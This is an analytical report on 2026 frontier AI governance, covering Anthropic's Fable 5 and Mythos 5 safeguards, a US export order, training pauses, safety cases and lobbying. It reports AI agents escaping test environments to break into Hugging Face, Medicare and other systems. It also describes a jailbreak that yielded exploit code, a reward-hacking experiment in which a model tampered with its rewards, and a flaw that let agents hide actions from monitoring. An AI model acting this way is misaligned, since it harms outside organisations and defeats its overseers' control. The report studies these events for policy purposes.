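
| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5, June | Mythos 5, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Glasswing partners and over 40 other organisations | General public | Existing Mythos Preview users, with selected biologists to follow |
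| Cybersecurity requests | Allowed for defensive work | Passed to a weaker model | Allowed for defensive work |
| Price per million input / output tokens | $25 / $125 | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |

Classifiers in Fable 5 screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5 and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests, though it knew some customers would dislike this.

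The underlying model had not become safer since April. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, but said the safeguards had changed. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. Outside testers then spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, and found none. The AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

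Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic had said in April what it was waiting for, which makes the speed of the release less suspicious. A more serious weakness is that Anthropic set the condition itself and decided when it had met it. It also admitted it was in a hurry, writing that it had wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Broad safeguards let it sell quickly without opening the most dangerous functions to everyone, but they hindered biologists and programmers with harmless questions.

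### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

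The government did not publish the letter. Reporters obtained copies, and officials confirmed parts of the story later.

| Date | Event | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce imposes the licence requirement | Anthropic's statement; press copies of the letter |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts approved users of Mythos 5 | Press copies of a second letter; Anthropic's confirmation |
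| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Lutnick's post on X; Anthropic's statement |
| July | The head of export controls defends the order | Testimony to a House committee |

A US official told Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the first letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Lutnick's post of 30 June, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to "the controls in the June 12 letter". The order therefore certainly existed, but the reasons for it are less clear.

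Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern (carried in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing the laws (reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The two accounts can both be accurate if Lutnick named the risk that the law requires but gave no facts to support it. Anthropic also said it had received no specific details in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day.

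Anthropic believed a jailbreak had prompted the order. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon owned a stake in Anthropic and so had much to lose from a shutdown. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

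Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export control agency, would neither confirm nor deny that report when he testified in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified an emergency order. But Anthropic is describing the views of officials it had just negotiated with, and CAISI may have thought differently on 12 June.

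Anthropic also found that three less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the bypass exposed little new, although it comes from the company whose product was at stake. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it.

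An order based on nationality is also an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used the same method and the order shut out a hospital's security team in Canada. It makes more sense if Lutnick's main concern was foreign spies, but then he still needed a reason to cover every friendly country.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Reuters quoted an expert who said the department had never used that power. Commerce can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

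Such letters are common, especially for sales of chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that they usually concern named buyers, and calls an order covering every foreigner unprecedented.

Mayer Brown found that the order was new in two other ways. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also long held that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export, because the software never leaves the supplier's computers. Companies have relied on three opinions it published saying so between 2009 and 2014. Congress was meanwhile considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which it would have little reason to do if Commerce already had that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in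 Canada, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

The government can answer that the old opinions dealt with ordinary software. Someone who can use Mythos 5 remotely to find unknown flaws gets much of the benefit of having the model. That is a good reason for Congress to extend the law, but a weaker reason to interpret the existing text as already covering remote use.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether he had followed the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order,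 and said that is-informed letters do not need such a review. His answer covers the second of Lutnick's powers but leaves open whether Commerce could use the first without consultation.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he credited the company with "significant progress" and a commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back before the safer one. Officials could check a list of organisations but had no comparable way to check the general public.

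On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says the few that get through reveal too little to help an attacker. Still, the risk from repeated attempts explains why the company also monitors accounts for them.

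Anthropic publicly committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing for joint research, and working towards a shared voluntary industry standard. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. With such a scale, officials could have judged the Amazon report by set criteria rather than by how much it alarmed them.

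The published list may not be everything Anthropic agreed to. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, by another law firm, Spencer Fane, says that the specific terms remain undisclosed and that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the controls if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

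Anthropic had said publicly that government should be able to block unsafe releases. It repeated this on the day of the order, but asked for a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". This request was consistent with its earlier position, because the order came in a private letter that gave no evidence and no criteria for lifting it. Still, the company had no good way to refuse once the letter arrived, and it made promises whose full terms are not public.

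The order affected other developers too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. OpenAI did so at the government's request and called it a short-term step. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, which makes it difficult to call the scheme voluntary.

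### The government as customer and opponent

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems under the supply-chain-risk designation, other parts of the government were seeking access to Mythos. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing the day before the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation. The company was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with officials. It later listed the Treasury, Commerce, the national cyber director's office and national security agencies among those it had worked with over the spring. Government agencies were among those that regained access when Commerce eased its order on 26 June, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

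Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. There is some support for this, since officials ordered Anthropic to limit Fable 5 but only asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The difference could also be due to timing. OpenAI had shown its model to the government and had not yet released it, so a request was enough, whereas Fable 5 was already on sale when the Amazon report reached officials. The speed of the settlement is also evidence against retaliation, because Commerce settled in 18 days, once Anthropic changed a classifier and made promises, while the Pentagon dispute was still in court months later.

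Officials may not have been contradicting themselves, since a department can want a model for finding flaws in its software and still refuse to have it in a weapon. But Judge Lin cited officials' interest in Mythos against the government, and that interest also gave Anthropic some bargaining power it had lacked in February.

### Danger, capacity or publicity

Anthropic says it withheld Mythos Preview because the model was dangerous. Sceptics have suggested that the company was short of computing capacity or wanted publicity. All three reasons could have played a part, but they lead to different expectations about who would get the model, at what price and when.

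Some evidence supports the explanation that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it lacked computing capacity. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much per token as Fable 5. If price roughly follows the cost of serving a model, the same servers could handle far less work with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also acknowledged being short of capacity in June. It initially included Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, and promised to make it a standard part of subscriptions "when sufficient capacity allows". The shortage may have been as bad in April.

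However, Anthropic's handling of that shortage in June weakens the explanation for April. Customers who paid by usage got Fable 5 with no end date, while subscribers on flat fees would have to buy usage credits after two weeks. Anthropic could have rationed Mythos Preview by price too, charging $25 and $125 to anyone willing to pay. Instead it gave $100 million of usage to organisations it had picked for their role in security. Scarce servers might explain why it chose few users, but not why it chose those users or why it later blocked cybersecurity requests in Fable 5. Cheaper serving probably did help make a general launch possible by June.

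Publicity is harder to rule out, because a real danger also helps advertise the model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview alongside some of the world's best-known companies, and by June it had confidentially filed to go public. In the launch post for Fable 5, it claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. That claim would appeal to buyers but might also alarm officials. Lutnick sent his letter three days after the post.

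Anthropic allowed outside checks that a campaign only about publicity would have avoided. It let a government institute test the model, and it reported flaws to the software's maintainers, who could check whether they were real. For unrepaired flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let others confirm later that it knew the details at the time. Anthropic also gave up some weeks of sales of its best model, but this proves little by itself because the attention may have been worth more than those sales. The outside evidence would hold even if publicity had been one of the motives.

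The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, published the post "Misplaced panic over AI progress" in May. METR, a research non-profit, had by then added Mythos Preview to its graph of how long a software task AI can complete. The figure was about 16 hours of human work, and ClawdBytes (2026) describes the reaction to it as a meltdown. According to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, a machine-written summary, Marcus objected that METR counts a task length as reached when a model succeeds only half the time. He added that performance on software tasks is weak evidence of general intelligence, and that the gains may have come from attaching conventional software tools to models rather than from making the models larger.

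The British results answer the objection about reliability fairly well, at least for hacking. The AI Security Institute counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length only if it succeeds 80% of the time. By that stricter measure, the institute estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then beat the trend, completing all six of the longest tasks in the set every time. The institute also recalculated METR's figures at 80% and found a doubling time of about four months. The exact pace is uncertain, because six tasks are a small sample and the institute had few timings of human experts to compare them with, but the length of task that models can complete is clearly increasing.

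Attackers also don't need a reliable tool if they can try again after failing. At a success rate of 3 in 10, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). If defenders are alert, the first failure might expose the attacker, and the chance would be much lower.

Marcus has a stronger argument about general intelligence, since success at hacking doesn't show that a model can do most human work. But Anthropic didn't need to claim that Mythos Preview could do so to justify withholding it. It also doesn't matter to the victim of an attack whether the model's ability came from size or from better tools. His criticism applies more to forecasts of AI progress than to the April 2026 decision, for which the institute's tests are more relevant evidence.

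Anthropic's later conduct also fits the danger explanation best. On 6 October it replaced the single Glasswing list with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. The tiers cover its newest general models as well as Mythos 5.1, and each has fewer blocks than the public versions. By then the novelty had worn off and Anthropic was selling models of this class widely, but it was still checking who could use them for hacking. A company can charge for such access too, so the tiers may also prove profitable.

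## Incidents, training pauses and releases in 2026

Restricting who may use a model does not prevent the harm it can do while its maker is still training or testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Fortune (2026) reported that they also breached four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Over the next five months OpenAI paused training twice, shelved one model and released several others. Anthropic found similar incidents of its own and also paused some of its work.

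### What OpenAI stopped and what it released

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. For two weeks, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and learns from rewards for good results. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

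| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI paused or held back | For how long | What it released or kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned training run | Several weeks | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| 1 to 3 September | Astra's advanced cyber functions, except for selected testers | No end date given | GPT-6 Astra, rated "Critical" on 1 September and rolled out from 3 September |
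| 20 September to 1 October | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Existing models |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model |
| 17 November | | | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The second pause followed a smaller incident. A model in training reached another company's chatbot, although OpenAI believed it had cut the model off from the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its own training systems. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still connected those systems to the outside world, so OpenAI had good reason to pause.

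OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI's most capable models now train without live internet access, using a stored copy of the web. OpenAI announced the restart and this change on 23 October, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force for 22 days after it ended.

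OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product, because of how it behaved. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what customers pay for in an agent, but it also made this model harder to trust.

OpenAI filled the gap in its range 50 days later with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Exame also cited Axios interviews in which OpenAI and Anthropic staff said that some unreleased models were more capable than any on sale but harder to control, and might never be released. In early December OpenAI was therefore training again and selling new models while debating whether to release others.

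### Selling a model rated "Critical"

Astra forced OpenAI to decide what it would do when a model reached the Critical threshold, because its 2025 framework had left that question open. A model crosses this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

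On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might qualify and told the White House that it would delay the release. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. The decision is better evidence that a capability threshold can slow a company down than anything in the record of Anthropic's policy. But the Hugging Face incident had happened only weeks before, and OpenAI might have acted less firmly without it.

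OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored perfectly on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Outside these tests, it also broke through the defences of a hardened web browser.

OpenAI released Astra two days after the rating and 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI divided access much as Anthropic had with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced cyber work, while a small group of testers got more access, and a wider programme for defenders was to follow. OpenAI accepted that its filters would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

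In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Separate filters backed up these refusals. OpenAI also tested whether models would attack the systems around them instead of solving a hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

The last result shows only that Astra avoids one known failure, because OpenAI modelled the test on the July incident. Other failures could take a different form. Astra's good test results evidently did not carry over to its successor, which OpenAI held back because of unauthorised behaviour less than four weeks after Astra's release.

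### Anthropic's incidents and pauses

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,000 test runs. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had noticed, so the breaches might never have come to light without the company's search. On 4 August the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests.

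In both cases the models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their capabilities. In the July incidents, an outside testing company had also left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) puts part of the blame on the models, which had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task and may have explained away signs that their targets were real.

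Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, but had resumed both under stricter rules by 31 August. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the same date, but some was still waiting for manual review or better monitoring. Nolan (2026) noted that only one other leading developer, OpenAI, had revealed such a pause before. Stopping the outside tests removed a source of accidents, but until they resumed, Anthropic had less independent information about how dangerous its new models were.

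Other measures in the same announcement predate the incidents. In April Anthropic paused changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks its models train on, for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of them for faults. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These measures were substantial sacrifices, but they did not cover outside evaluations, where the July incidents happened.

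An experiment by Anthropic helps explain why it is worth stopping training to inspect the tasks. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. If faulty tasks teach dangerous habits, training on them for longer can make a model more dangerous, and pausing to repair them reduces the danger instead of only delaying it. Anthropic does not claim that such tasks caused all of the incidents.

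In a later account, Anthropic conceded that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This is serious because both companies base release decisions on such checks. A company can follow its safety framework and still release a dangerous model if the tests miss the danger.

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a further slowdown in an essay on pacing AI. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and build better protections for model weights. Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is closer than the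 summer pauses to the restraint the company promised in 2023, although its February 2026 policy no longer required such restraint.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to research. Amodei spoke of "costly delays" in November. Neither put a figure on the cost, which is hard to estimate from sales.

Press reports put OpenAI's revenue run rate at over $40 billion in August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. If both figures are right, it grew by as much as 75% in the roughly seven weeks between one pause and the next. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year, so either sales rose sharply over the summer or the figures measure different things.

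Even an accurate run rate would not show what a pause cost, because customers pay for models that are already finished. According to Yicai, Altman said the first pause would delay OpenAI's later releases but not its next one. OpenAI would lose revenue when those later models reached the market late.

If a pause delayed a $30 billion increase in a company's run rate by two weeks, the company would lose roughly $1.15 billion in income ($30 billion × 14 ÷ 365). A six-week delay would cost about $3.5 billion. The true loss would be smaller if other work filled the time, and larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. A loss of $1.15 billion would be significant for OpenAI, which had an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter, but the company could bear it.

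Permanent safeguards may slow a developer more than a short pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. With a fixed supply of computers, the company could do about a sixth less of that activity (1 − 1 ÷ 1.2), which over a year is like stopping it for two months. The estimate applies only to the monitored part of OpenAI's work and varies between tasks. But a developer that dropped such monitoring would work faster all year, and outsiders would find that harder to notice than a cancelled pause.

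OpenAI had commercial reasons not to slow down. Some of its shareholders were disappointed with its growth, according to Yicai, while Anthropic reported more than $11.5 billion for the same quarter. This makes it less likely that the summer pause was only for show. But after its agents had broken into other companies' systems, OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop, since another break-in could have brought lawsuits and harsher regulation. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up sales of a model that had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

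How much a developer loses by pausing also depends on what its rivals do. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom (2026) reported that OpenAI later cited its pause as a choice that had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This is the lack of assurance that makes cooperation fail in a Stag Hunt. Anthropic had also paused some of its training that summer, but neither company could rely on the other to do so.

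### Who could check

OpenAI revealed its first pause after some of the work had resumed, and its two main accounts gave no start or end date. Commenters quoted by Yicai called the security work a black box. Some suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. No evidence supports these suspicions, but outsiders could not disprove them. An independent reviewer with access to a company's computing records could check whether a large run had stopped.

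On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported the first outside findings that bear on OpenAI's repairs. During a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

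On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. The assessors can get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, the kind of work the company had put on hold in August.

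Altman had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the arrangement falls well short of that (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

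The terms for publishing are better than those for talking to staff. Apollo will write two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The restriction on interviews matters most for judging pauses, because employees would know whether managers had pressed them to restart. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but insisted that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

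### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI called for developers to document the safety of their training before continuing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the idea to every frontier reinforcement-learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI models gain unexpected abilities that make such an argument hard to complete.

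The argument would have to cover how the company trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague from another team would then look for weaknesses in the argument and write a report. Senior reviewers, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. A run would stop automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings and tell the affected outsiders as soon as possible.

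Letting any one reviewer stop a run is a stronger safeguard than requiring a majority vote. If each of three reviewers had an independent 50% chance of stopping a dangerous run, at least one would stop it in 87.5% of cases (1 − 0.5³). But the reviewers read the same document and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss the same problems and feel the same pressure to continue. The proposal also lets auditors check the evidence, which could reduce this weakness if the auditors are independent.

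The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out that the guidelines cover only training, not use by staff or release to customers. OpenAI has since extended the approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review at each stage from research to public release, and says that requirements such as safety cases slow its releases. This is a larger change than either pause, because OpenAI used to continue unless it had a reason to stop and must now justify continuing, although it still decides for itself whether the justification is good enough.

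### The Medicare case and disclosure to governments

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of it in August, but the case was not reported until 10 September. An Australian parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

Twelve weeks passed between the access and the report. For most of that time OpenAI apparently did not know what its agents had done, which is worrying in itself, since a company can't warn anyone about activity it has not noticed. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to report the access, depending on when in August it found out. A government needs that time to check its systems, close the security gap and find out whether other intruders used it.

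A warning marked as provisional would have let Australian officials start their own checks while OpenAI continued its inquiry. OpenAI can fairly say that it needed to establish the facts first. It was reviewing a lot of agent activity after the Hugging Face incident, and a premature warning can send officials after the wrong culprit, because it is not always clear whose agent was responsible. Transluce, for example, reported attempts to hack a Canadian government website in late September but said it could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although they resembled the company's earlier incidents.

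A developer also has reasons to delay disclosure. A government that learns of a breach may cancel a contract, open an investigation or support a stricter law, and the developer usually knows more about the incident than the government does. Disclosure can depend heavily on outside pressure. After an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Anthropic announced its July incidents about nine days after OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search.

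By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. OpenAI acted responsibly in telling them, but the number also shows how much activity had gone unnoticed. Its September guidelines call for prompt notice to affected outsiders, but they are voluntary, so OpenAI decides when it knows enough to notify them.

### The Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and California

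In September US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the FTC investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

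Senator Hawley's inquiry concerns one company and one incident, and he can make the company's answers public. The FTC's inquiry covers the industry, so the agency could compare what several developers knew and when they disclosed it. The FTC can also compel companies to hand over documents, which OpenAI's invited assessors cannot do.

California went further in November and sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reported. OpenAI can answer these allegations by pointing to two pauses and a shelved model, though California can reply that the pauses came after the damage. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, traces the problem to two months before the July disclosure, when models in training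 learned to exploit their training systems. If the case goes far enough that OpenAI must produce its internal records, they could show when staff first saw the warning signs and who decided to carry on.

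## Lobbying on AI law, from California's SB 1047 to federal pre-emption

California's legislature passed SB 1047 two years before the state sued OpenAI. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Later state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, and OpenAI now says it supports these laws. Since 2025 the main dispute has been over federal pre-emption, meaning a national law or order that overrides state laws on the same matter. Two rival political networks, both with money from the AI industry, spent more than $110 million on the 2026 elections.

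### Licensing in Washington, lighter rules in Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication. He also wanted developers to test such models internally and externally before release and publish the results (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The licensing agency he proposed could "take that license away" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). A licence is one of the strictest kinds of rule because the company needs permission before it can sell anything.

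OpenAI had taken a different position in Europe eight months earlier. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, which puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" by itself, although people might use it in risky ways. eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023) reports that Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk task, not on those that build general-purpose models.

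The draft that European legislators approved in June 2023 set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", a separate category, instead of treating general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI had encouraged the separate category, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, an advocacy group, said OpenAI "got what they asked for", International Business Times reported. Two much larger companies wanted the same thing, so the result can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

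The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. Altman wanted licences for models above a set capability threshold, and OpenAI could reasonably think that GPT-3, released in 2020, fell below it. But his licensing proposal had no legal text or date, so it committed OpenAI to nothing. OpenAI asked for lighter regulation when it lobbied on the European draft, which was about to become binding.

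### SB 1047 and its veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and could not have released a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing them. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

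Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied in an open letter that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that a bill was under consideration. Altman had asked for a federal licence, not a state one, so the two positions were arguably consistent. However, no comparable federal bill was close to passing, so defeating SB 1047 left developers with no such rule.

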